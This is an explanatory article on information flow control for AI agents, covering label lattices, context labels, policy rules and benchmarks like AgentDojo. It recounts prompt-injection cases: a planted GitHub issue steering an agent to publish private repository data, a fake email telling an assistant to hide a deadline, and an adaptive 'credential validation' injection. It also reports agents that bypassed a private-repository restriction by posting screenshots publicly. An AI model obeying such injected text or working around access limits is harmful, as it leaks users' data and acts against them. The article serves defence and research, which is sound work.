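# Information flow control for AI agents: restricting network egress and side effects by what is in the context

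## How an AI agent leaks data, and the idea of controlling flows

Information flow control is a computer security method that limits where data may go according to where it came from. Every piece of data carries a label, which is also attached to anything a program computes from that data. Before anything leaves the program, a check compares its labels with the destination. Since about 2024, researchers and software companies have been applying the method to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, request actions such as sending an email or fetching a web page, and read the results. Such an agent may open a user's private files and a stranger's web page, then write to a third person. The aim is to keep the private files out of that message and to keep the stranger from deciding what it contains, even if the model doesn't notice anything wrong.

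Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, breaks the procedure into three steps. First, software labels each piece of data that enters the agent with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. The software then passes these labels on to everything the agent derives from the data, so a summary of two documents is open only to people who may read both. Finally, before each action, a policy engine (ordinary code outside the model) uses the labels to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person.

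### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. A developer turns the model into an agent by writing a program around it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The program keeps a conversation history, which begins with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It sends this history to the model with a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to run a certain function with certain arguments. The program runs the function, appends the result to the history and sends the whole history to the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer.

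Suppose a user asks an agent to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The program runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the model's context. The model then outputs a request to send a message, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments, and afterward tells the user that the job is done. The model only writes requests, and the program carries them out, so there is a natural place for a check between the request and the action.

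Before each round, the program joins the entire history into a single string called the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The context contains the system prompt, the user's request and the body of every email, one after another. Markers show which part came from whom, but they are only more input, and nothing forces the model to treat an instruction in an email differently from an instruction by the user.

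Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve, and never talks to the model directly. Such attacks worked against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, among other systems. The paper lists several ways to deliver them, such as web-page text that human visitors cannot see, emails to an assistant that reads the inbox, and code that other programmers import. The programmer Simon Willison had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally strict separation, and it would be hard to give them one because, as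 Willison points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), following instructions in text is what makes them useful.

### One attack from start to finish

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on a coding agent. GitHub is a website that hosts code in public and private repositories. Anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, and GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and write whatever its user can.

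The researchers, who work for a security company, set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories for personal projects. Acting as the attacker, they filed an issue on the Pacman repository. In the issue, which Willison transcribed in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they praised the project and regretted that its author was not better known. As a remedy, they proposed reading the README file (the introductory page) of every repository the author has and adding a chapter.

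Acting as the user, the researchers then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues on the public repository. The agent fetched the issues and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read the private repositories, then opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public Pacman repository, where anyone could see it. The proposed change included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

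Every tool worked as intended. The agent had the user's permission to read the private repositories and to open pull requests, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

In the GitHub attack, private data reached people with no right to it, which is a failure of confidentiality. A stranger's text also determined what the agent did, which is a failure of integrity. The attack required both failures, but either can occur without the other.

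An attack can compromise an agent's integrity without leaking any secret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario of this kind from a public contest in attacking agents. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. As a result, the user misses the deadline.

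An agent can leak confidential data without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft, a user named Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has emailed to ask about them. An agent that has read both emails may well include the figures in its reply to Marco. Similar leaks have happened on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers a finding by the security firm Glow about coding agents that shared screenshots of their work with reviewers. The agents could not attach images to a pull request in a private repository, so they put the images in a public one and linked to them. Some of the screenshots contained client information and financial data. At one organisation, agents had saved the workaround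 as a reusable skill, and many of them then applied it to every development ticket.

A defence that only detects attackers would miss both the screenshots and the reply to Marco. Microsoft's article offers a rule of thumb that covers all these cases: anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because the model made a mistake or an attacker injected instructions.

### The three dangerous capabilities and the Rule of Two

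Willison's "lethal trifecta" lists the three conditions behind the GitHub attack: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. If any one is missing, an attacker cannot steal the data this way. Outward communication is hard to remove because any tool that can make a web request can send data out, as an email tool can. Software that fetches a page or loads an image has to transmit its address, which can contain the stolen data. A link that the agent shows to the user can leak data in the same way when the user clicks on it.

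Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the list into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Meta's B and C are broader than Willison's versions, because "sensitive systems" and "change state" also cover harms such as a fraudulent bank transfer, which need not leak any confidential data.

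Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that manages an inbox. An attacker sends the bot a spam email with instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. To prevent this, the developer can remove A by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running the bot without real private data. Another option is to restrict C, so that the bot writes only to trusted recipients or sends a draft only after a person has checked it.

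This is sensible advice for someone deciding which tools to connect, but it is based on what an agent could read rather than what it has read. This can make the rule too strict. An assistant with a mailbox, a web browser and the ability to send email has all the properties, so the rule requires supervision even in a session where the assistant only looks up a train timetable on a public website and sends it to a colleague. The rule can also be too permissive. If Alex's assistant accepted mail only from trusted colleagues, it would have just B and C, so it would satisfy the rule but could still send Priya's figures to Marco. Meta acknowledges this limit and notes that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' own mistakes.

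Some proposed remedies already take the session's history into account. Meta allows an agent to change configuration mid-session. The agent may first browse the web without access to private data, then gain that access once its outward communication is permanently disabled. Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may access only one repository per session. This rule would have stopped the GitHub attack, but it would also stop an agent from comparing two public repositories, because it checks only the repositories' names and owners, not whether their contents are secret.

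Labels supply the missing information. Microsoft's treatment of the same attack labels content from a public repository as public and untrusted, and content from a private repository as private and trusted. Once the context contains both, a policy forbids the agent from posting publicly. An agent that has worked only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue without interruption.

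### Why instructions and detectors give no guarantee

A developer can try simpler defenses, such as telling the model in the system prompt to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, or running a separate detector that scans incoming text for attacks. These help, but they depend on how a model responds to text that the attacker wrote and can keep rewriting.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded against most of them more than 90 percent of the time. One defence, Spotlighting, marks the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Success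 rates against these two defences were as low as 1 percent for stock attacks from a benchmark, but above 95 percent for a search program that kept mutating its attacks. One text that beat Prompt Sandwiching was written as an access policy that required a "credential validation" before the user's request could go ahead. The validation steps included inviting an outsider to the company's Slack. Repeating the user's request does little against such a text, because the malicious steps are presented as a precondition for fulfilling that request.

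Vendors often advertise that their detectors catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate Willison calls a failing grade by web security standards. According to Invariant Labs, many off-the-shelf detectors miss attacks like the one on GitHub. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states, "Instructions alone are a weak defense", and advises companies to stop untrusted context from authorising consequential actions by itself.

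Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In a contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed against some attempts, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, so real attackers would usually do worse. Later success rates are lower still for the best models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from an injection benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded in 20.0 percent of cases with 15 attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos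 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

Extra layers of defense help further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran with a scanner for incoming text and a filter on dangerous actions, compared with 3.7 percent without them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes older models such as GPT-4o-mini, found a higher average rate of 19.6 percent.

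A rate of 0.2 percent may be good enough for many purposes, but sending messages costs an attacker almost nothing. If that rate held in the field, one email sent to 100,000 agents would take over about 200 of them. A result of zero in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of a little over 2 percent, if the scenarios are treated as independent trials. Cleverer wording does not weaken a check on labels, because the wording plays no part in the decision, but the check fails if a label is wrong or if the agent has an exit that the check does not cover.

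### Where the idea comes from

The approach dates from 1973, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation on a US Air Force project, set out rules for computers that hold documents at several levels of secrecy. One rule forbids people to read above their clearance. The other, the "star property", forbids a program with access to secret files to write into less secret ones. This second rule is needed because the Air Force might trust a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an open file, but a program that the officer runs could contain hidden code that does it. An AI agent with a stranger's instructions in its context poses much the same risk as that program.

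Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity. In the strict version, a trusted process may not read untrustworthy data. Biba also described a milder version, in which the process may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, which restricts what it may do next. Microsoft's scheme for agents resembles the milder version because the agent may open a stranger's email but then loses permission to take certain actions.

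Dorothy Denning supplied the general theory in her 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least restrictive label that covers them both. Anything a program computes from two labeled inputs gets the label that covers both. Levels of secrecy, lists of permitted readers and grades of trust can all be arranged this way.

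Taint tracking applies the theory while a program runs. In 2007 Philipp Vogt and colleagues modified the Firefox browser so that cookies and other sensitive data kept a mark as scripts on a page copied and combined them. The browser could then warn the user when a script was about to send marked data to a third party. TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues presented in 2010, marked data such as location on Android phones and raised an alert when marked data reached the network. In a test of 30 popular apps, it found possible misuse of private information in 20.

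Language models make this kind of tracking much less precise. In a phone app, the tracker can detect that one variable went into a message and another did not. A model computes each word from its whole context, so the cautious assumption is that anything it writes may depend on anything it has read. Restrictions then accumulate as a session goes on, and the agent can end up barred from harmless actions. Security researchers call this problem label creep. One has to measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

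### AgentDojo and its measures

The usual test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives agents realistic tasks while attackers interfere. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and invented emails, transactions or bookings. The 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill from a file or counting the day's appointments. The attacker's goals include sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases, and puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it.

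| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The benchmark has grown since then, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.

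After each test case, ordinary code determines the outcome by checking the simulated world, for example whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because a good injection might fool the judge too. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. The benchmark measures it with and without attacks, and under attack a task counts only if the agent also avoids any harmful side effect. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024, every model completed less than 66 percent of the tasks even without attacks, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 percent of cases.

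The two measures should be read together, since an agent that refuses every request blocks every attack but completes no tasks. AgentDojo counts only harm that an attacker intended, so its attack success rate would miss a leak like the one to Marco. A low rate against its stock attacks is also little evidence that a defence based on prompting works. Nasr and colleagues saw the rate on AgentDojo rise from 1 percent to more than 95 percent. Stock attacks are less of a problem for testing a label check, which ignores the attacker's phrasing. Utility is often the more informative measure for such a check, because it shows how many of the 97 tasks the agent can still finish under the restrictions.

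## Labels on data and on the agent's context

The labels on an agent's data record who may observe the data (confidentiality) and what sources influenced it (integrity), as described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). To restrict where data goes, software also needs a rule for where data with a given label may go and a rule for labeling the result when an agent combines data from several sources. Denning's 1976 lattice model provides both rules.

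### The order and the join

An order on labels, called "may flow to" and written ⊑, determines where data may go. If x ⊑ y, a program may move data with label x to a place with label y, and y is at least as restrictive as x. Denning derived the properties of this order from what programs can already do. If a program may copy a value from a to b and from b to c, banning a direct copy from a to c would be pointless, because the program can make the same copy in two steps. Therefore, if x ⊑ y and y ⊑ z, then x ⊑ z must hold.

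When data labeled x is combined with data labeled y, the result gets the join of the two labels, written x ⊔ y. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A looser label could leak data. If a program may write the sum a + b to a file but may not write a to it, the program can set b to zero and write the sum, which reveals a. A stricter label would add no protection, because a program that may write both a and b to a file can write them separately and combine them there.

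Data with a joined label may therefore go to a destination if and only if data from each of its sources may go there. An agent's software can store a single label for everything the agent has read and still get the right answer at every check. The order in which the agent reads files doesn't affect the label, and neither does reading the same file twice.

### From two levels to lists of people

The simplest scheme has two levels of confidentiality, with public ⊑ secret, and two of integrity, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. The order ⊑ always runs toward more restriction, so untrusted data ranks above trusted data, even though people tend to think of trusted data as "higher". A trusted figure may go into an untrusted document, but an untrusted sentence may not go anywhere that accepts only trusted data. Anything an agent derives from secret data is also secret, and the same rule applies to untrusted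 data.

Pairing the two schemes gives four labels:

| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | the user's request, by default | all four labels |
| trusted, secret | a file in a private repository | trusted, secret; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, public | a stranger's bug report | untrusted, public; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, secret | a summary of the private file and the bug report | untrusted, secret |

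Neither of the two middle labels may flow to the other, so their join is stricter than both. In the GitHub attack, the agent's context took on that stricter label once it held both the planted issue and the private files.

With only the levels "public" and "secret", an office can't label a document as readable by Priya but not by Marco. Costa and colleagues use a richer scheme, in which a confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so {A, B, C} ⊑ {B, C}. The set of everyone corresponds to "public", and the empty set to data that nobody may read.

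An integrity label can likewise be the set of people who may have written the data. Here the join is the union, because anyone who could write to either document could have contributed to the combined text. In the same example, the combined label is A, B, C and D. A writer can also be a website. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a program that fetches a page from phony.com gets that site's name in its integrity label.

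Sets of readers have a longer history in programming languages. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) also records an owner for each set. In one example, Bob uses a tax program from a firm he doesn't trust. The program combines his finances with the firm's proprietary database, so the finished form is subject to both Bob's restriction and the firm's. Each owner can relax only their own restriction. A plain set of readers could specify the same people who may read the form, but not whose consent is needed to change who may read it.

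(Some authors turn the order around, so that lower means more restrictive, and then write "meet" where Costa and colleagues write "join". The sets come out the same.)

### The reply to Marco

Alex's mailbox shows the scheme at work. Priya sent her preview of the sales figures to Alex, so its readers are {Alex, Priya}. Marco's question about the figures has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Microsoft computes the label of a reply that the agent drafts after reading both:

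{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the set, so the agent must not send him the reply without asking. Priya isn't in it either, because the reply might repeat something that Marco told only Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the email's readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the reply's label would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply to Marco without asking.

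Now suppose the inbox also contains an email from Vera, who works for an outside supplier. Senders inside the company count as trusted, but Vera does not. As the agent opens the messages one by one, software keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything currently in the agent's context.

| Step | What enters the context | Label of the new item | Context label afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
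| 1 | Alex's request to answer the waiting emails | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| 2 | Priya's sales preview | trusted, {Alex, Priya} | trusted, {Alex, Priya} |
| 3 | Marco's question | trusted, {Alex, Marco} | trusted, {Alex} |
| 4 | Vera's email | untrusted, {Alex, Vera} | untrusted, {Alex} |
| 5 | the model's draft reply to Marco | untrusted, {Alex} | untrusted, {Alex} |

At step 5 the draft takes the context's label, regardless of the draft's content. A reply such as "Thanks, I'll get back to you next week" would get the same label as one that quotes the figures. If the agent had started with an empty context and opened only Marco's email, the same reply would have had the label {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent it to Marco.

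The context label can only become more restrictive as the run goes on. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for its own agent system, and also proves that the label can change only a limited number of times. Each change must remove at least one reader or one level of trust, so in a company of 50 people with two levels of trust there can be at most 51 changes. But a single change can remove many readers, and three emails were enough to remove almost everyone from the label of Alex's agent.

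### Where labels come from

Most labels come from records kept for other purposes. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. For integrity, they point to mail servers that authenticate senders under DMARC, a standard for detecting mail that falsely claims to come from a given domain. Software can then treat authenticated mail from the company's own domain differently from other mail.

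GitHub's MCP server has a labeling rule for each kind of result, and its Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev gives the reasons. Files in a public repository are untrusted because any outsider can get text into them through a pull request. Files in a private repository are trusted because only collaborators can change them. The list of a repository's collaborators is trusted because GitHub maintains it. The list is also private, even when the repository is public, because only people with write access can see it. Automated build logs are untrusted because they repeat whatever text the build produced, including text from strangers' code.

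The server labels private data with the word "private" instead of a list of readers. When the agent is about to send something, the software that runs the check looks up who has access. The list is therefore current, which helps if someone has left the project since the agent read the file.

GitHub has also built a finer scale of trust for its automated workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels, based on who wrote a piece of content and whether a maintainer has accepted it. From highest to lowest, they are code that maintainers have merged; content from owners, members and collaborators; content from outside contributors; content from anonymous or first-time users with no history; and content from blocked users. A component called a guard uses these roles to label each piece of content with a level. The component that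 enforces the policy only compares labels, so a developer who adds another data source has to write a new guard but doesn't have to change the enforcement code.

The two GitHub schemes label issues in private repositories differently. GitHub Next puts everything in private repositories on the "approved" level, while the rules on pkg.go.dev treat issue text as untrusted everywhere. The stricter rule seems safer, because a colleague may well paste a customer's complaint into an internal issue. The difference also shows how much judgement goes into labels that look like facts about a repository.

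Many tools come with no labeling rule. For these, Microsoft proposes using the short descriptions that MCP servers can give of their tools. If a tool reaches the open internet, its results are labeled untrusted, and if it requires a login, they are labeled private. Kravchenko and colleagues instead mark results from tools without a rule "Unknown" and let the agent keep working with them. When a later check depends on the missing label, a registered routine has to determine it, and if none can, the check fails.

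The model should not assign or handle labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, counts labels and the software that handles them among the components that everything else depends on. If a model assigned the labels, a stranger's email could contain text meant to persuade the model that the email was trustworthy.

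### How much data one label covers

A label can cover a whole tool result, one field of it, or a stretch of text within a field. Tools usually return structured data, such as a list of emails, each with a sender, date, subject and body. Costa and colleagues let a tool attach a label to any part of this structure, and the label covers everything nested inside that part. The body of a stranger's email can be labeled untrusted while the date, which the mail system wrote, is labeled trusted. An agent that needs only the dates can then work with trusted data alone.

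Microsoft uses the same idea for tool calls. In its example, an agent is about to post a message in a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, but the message text has its own label, which is trusted and limited to two readers. The labels can differ this way if the agent decided to post after reading an outsider's web page but took the text from an internal document without passing it through the model.

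GitHub's server instead puts a single joined label on each result. If a search finds issues in nine public repositories and one private one, the entire result is labelled private. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, separate labels would be risky because the agent receives all the items together and can copy them anywhere together. Someone might then release an item labelled "public" that contained private material from other items.

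Both choices suit the agents they serve. Fine labels are useful while software keeps the parts of a result separate, as Costa and colleagues' system does by storing restricted fields outside the context. Once the model has read the whole result, only the join of the parts' labels matters. Labels on stretches of text inside the context would be finer still, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that nothing in a stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) shows which tokens belong under one label. It suggests setting the boundaries from information the software already has, such as where a message starts and ends or which website a passage came from.

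### What a wrong label does

If a label is too permissive, data can leak even when every later check works correctly. GitHub's rules contain several exceptions for this reason. Even in a public repository, draft releases (versions that the maintainers are still preparing) and unpublished security advisories are visible only to people with write access. Such an advisory may describe a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet, and an agent that received it with the label "public" could post it anywhere. GitHub's server therefore labels a result private if it contains even one draft release or unpublished advisory.

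Attackers can exploit mistakes in integrity labels. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the intruder's comments still get the "approved" level. Authentication has a similar gap because it establishes where a text came from, not whether it is safe. For example, Priya may use her genuine account to forward a stranger's email that contains instructions.

Default labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues normally treat the user's request as trusted and public, though they allow other labels. If Alex types the sales figures into the request, the default labels them public and so doesn't protect them. When Costa and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, they labeled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This rule gives a clear baseline, but it requires a list of the attacks. It also labels the amount of a bank transaction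 trusted, although outside the benchmark a stranger who sends money can choose the amount.

A label that is too strict leaks nothing, but it stops harmless work. Suppose software gives a published press release the label {Alex}. Once the agent reads it, the join applies {Alex} to everything the agent writes, including messages that have nothing to do with the press release. A label that is too permissive matters only if nothing else in the context has the missing restriction. For example, the mislabeled advisory is still safe in a session where the agent has also read a private file from the same repository, if the same people may read both. A developer who is unsure about a label will probably choose the stricter one, and enough such choices make the agent hard to use.

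### One round of the tracking loop

Costa and colleagues built Fides, an agent system, and specified how labels move through it. Its basic version has a planner, which keeps the history and chooses the next action, and a loop, which carries out that action.

1. The loop passes the latest message and its label to the planner. At the start, this is the user's request.
2. The planner adds the message to the history. It replaces the context label with the join of the old context label and the message's label.
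3. If the message came from the user or a tool, the planner tells the loop to query the model. It supplies the history, with the context label, and the list of tools, which has the label "trusted, public".
4. The loop queries the model and gives the response the join of these two labels. Since "trusted, public" adds no restriction, the response gets the context label.
5. The planner receives the response. If the response requests a tool call, the planner copies its label onto the choice of tool and onto each argument.
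6. The loop submits the call and its labels to the security policy. If the call violates the policy, the loop stops. (In their tests, the agent instead received a notice of the refusal and could try something else.)
7. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool. It computes a new label by joining the labels on the call, on the arguments and on all stored data that the tool may read.
8. The loop puts this new label on the tool's result and on any stored data that the tool may write. The result becomes the latest message, and the next round begins.

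If the model gives a final answer at step 5 instead of requesting a tool, the loop returns the answer with its label and ends.

Step 7 adds the arguments' labels to the result because the result depends on the arguments and can reveal them. If the agent finds a customer's name in a secret file and searches the public web for it, every page returned is public, but the selection of pages reveals the name. Step 8 labels written data so that the agent can't remove a restriction by saving data and reading it back. If the agent saves Priya's figures in a note, for example, her restriction also applies to the note.

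Someone has to declare what each tool may read and write. This is easy for a tool that fetches one calendar entry, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands may read any file on the computer. Applied literally, step 7 would give every result from that tool the strictest combination of labels on the disk, even if the result were only the current date.

The list of tools gets a permissive label at step 3 because the system assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) excludes malicious instructions in tool descriptions from its threat model. Someone who connects an agent to an unknown tool server therefore can't rely on the labels alone.

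Microsoft has added a simple form of this loop to GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal coding agent, as an experimental option. The program updates a context label after each tool result and attaches the label to each tool call.

### The case for labeling output with everything

Step 4 causes most of the problems, because it applies the restrictions of every document in the context even to a one-line reply. The argument for step 4 has three premises.

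1. Any token in the context can influence any token that the model outputs.
2. Nobody can yet tell from the model which tokens actually influenced a given output.
3. A label guarantees something only if it is at least as restrictive as the label of everything that influenced the data.

The output needs a label at least as restrictive as every label in the context, and the join of those labels is the least restrictive label that meets this condition.

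A few sentences in a long context can change what an agent does, as happens in every successful prompt injection. This influence may leave no visible trace. Suppose the agent reads in Priya's preview that sales fell sharply, and then advises Marco to postpone his plans. Marco has learned something about the preview's contents, but a program that compared the two texts would find no match, because the reply contains no figures and shares no phrase with the preview.

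We do not yet know how to tell which inputs affected a language model's output, though that may change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the spread of labels through language models as an open problem and concludes that, for now, one can only assume the output depends on all the inputs. Asking the model which documents it used would not solve this, because an attacker's text could also contain instructions for answering that question.

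Denning's rule is just as conservative for ordinary programs, but it causes fewer unnecessary restrictions there, because such programs consist of thousands of small steps with one or two inputs each, and most steps never touch the secret data. A language model behaves like one large function that takes the entire context as input, so under the rule any secret in the context restricts everything the model outputs.

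A developer can give up the guarantee in exchange for fewer restrictions. Costa and colleagues call their rule sound but possibly too conservative, and mention methods that estimate which inputs mattered. *Sightline* (2026), one such method, removed 50.0 percent of the unnecessary labels in a test with a small model, but missed real flows at a rate of 3.9 percent. A developer who can't accept such misses still has to put less into the context to get a looser label.

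### Label creep

Label creep, the build-up of restrictions, can end in what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Sightline* defines label creep more narrowly, counting only labels from inputs that did not flow into the output. The narrower definition is helpful because it excludes strict labels on text that really does contain a secret, which are correct even if they are inconvenient.

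Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in one session, and one of them, at a random position, returns secret data. That call and all later ones then involve the secret label. This averages 10.5 of the 20 calls, so one secret document restricts about half the session.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of this loss a developer can avoid by dividing the work among several agents. It uses a simulator with no language model. Each simulated agent has its own context and label, and linked agents can pass context to one another. A task is a random collection of tool calls, some of which need the output of others, and the simulator normally distributes the calls among the agents at random. Some calls introduce a "high-sensitivity" label. Any agent that makes such a call, or receives context from an agent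 with the label, keeps the label for the rest of the task.

They measured utility loss as the share of calls that were high-sensitivity, meaning calls that introduced the label or took place in a context that already had it. They compared this with the loss in an ideal network for each task, where two agents have a direct link exactly when one needs the other's output. The difference is the excess loss, which a better arrangement could avoid.

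The excess loss depended on how the agents were connected. With five working agents and a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, it was about 5 percentage points for a star, in which all messages pass through a central coordinator, about 4 for a hierarchy of managers, and about 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other, did as well as the ideal network. In the other arrangements, messages often pass through agents that don't need them, and each of these agents picks up the label. The excess loss was greater in longer tasks.

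Across nine networks, the loss was lower where more of the possible links existed (rank correlation −0.96) and higher where messages had to travel farther (0.87). A rank correlation compares two orderings, and ranges from −1 when they are exact opposites to 1 when they match perfectly. Both correlations are strong, but nine networks is a small sample, and the two results are nearly the same finding because adding links to a network shortens the paths through it.

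Two other changes reduced the loss. The first was to use more agents, up to 20, because each separate context confines the label to part of the work. However, a larger mesh has more links to monitor, with 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. A sparser random network came close to the mesh's results with 70 percent fewer links on average. The second change was to give the sensitive calls to a few agents instead of spreading them out, for instance by having one agent handle all the banking. This lowered the loss in every network tested.

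No arrangement eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent it. Part of this conclusion follows from their definitions. If 10 of 20 calls introduce the sensitive label, the measure can't fall below 50 percent in any network, because it includes those 10 calls. The simulator also can't remove a label from an agent. The loss above that floor in the ideal network is more informative. It comes from calls that need the output of a sensitive call, or that go to an agent that has already handled sensitive data.

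The percentages are not shares of failed tasks. A call in a restricted context may still be allowed, as when an agent with a secret in its context looks up an appointment in Alex's calendar. But a single blocked call can make a task fail if that call was needed to send the result. How much work an agent loses depends on which calls the policy forbids under each label.

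## Which actions each label permits

A label restricts an agent only if a policy specifies which tools may run under that label. Most such policies combine two rules, which Costa and colleagues write as formulas. One rule protects secrets, following Bell and LaPadula, and the other protects actions, following Biba.

### The two basic rules

The confidentiality rule applies to every call that sends data somewhere. Let S be the set of people who may read the data, and R the set of people who can read the channel, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. The call may go ahead only if

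R ⊆ S

so everyone who can read the channel must be allowed to read the data. (In the notation of the previous section, this is S ⊑ R.) The draft reply to Marco has S = {Alex} and R = {Marco}, so it fails. Everyone can read a public web page, so only public data may go there.

The consequential-action rule applies to calls that can do harm even if they reveal nothing, such as paying someone, deleting a file or changing a password. The choice of tool has a label, ℓ₀, and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The call may run only if the integrity part of the join

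ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

is "trusted", so trusted data alone must have led to the action. In a simple agent, every part of a call takes the context label, and the rule then means that the agent can't pay anyone after reading a stranger's text.

Deciding which calls are consequential is easy for a banking tool but hard for a web browser, where the same "click" tool may follow a link or delete an account. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim et al., 2026), a flow-control system for browser agents, classifies actions by website. It assumes that users have accounts only on sites they trust. Clicks and form submissions therefore count as consequential only on trusted sites, where they could act on the user's account. The confidentiality rule applies on both trusted and untrusted sites.

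### What each rule stops without the other

Either rule would have stopped the GitHub attack. One forbids putting private files in a public pull request. The other forbids opening a pull request when the context is untrusted, as it was once the agent had read the planted issue.

The confidentiality rule alone limits the damage an attacker can do, but the attacker can still take control of the agent. A malicious email could make Alex's agent delete files or pay a bill. It could also make the agent send Priya a misleading message, as long as Priya is allowed to read everything the message might contain.

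The consequential-action rule alone allows the reply to Marco. Priya and Marco are both trusted colleagues, so the context stays trusted even though it contains figures that Marco shouldn't see. Costa and colleagues describe this setup as a form of "robust declassification": secrets can leave only from a trusted context, so one can assume that the release was intentional. That assumption is wrong for the reply to Marco, because Alex never meant to release anything and the agent made a mistake.

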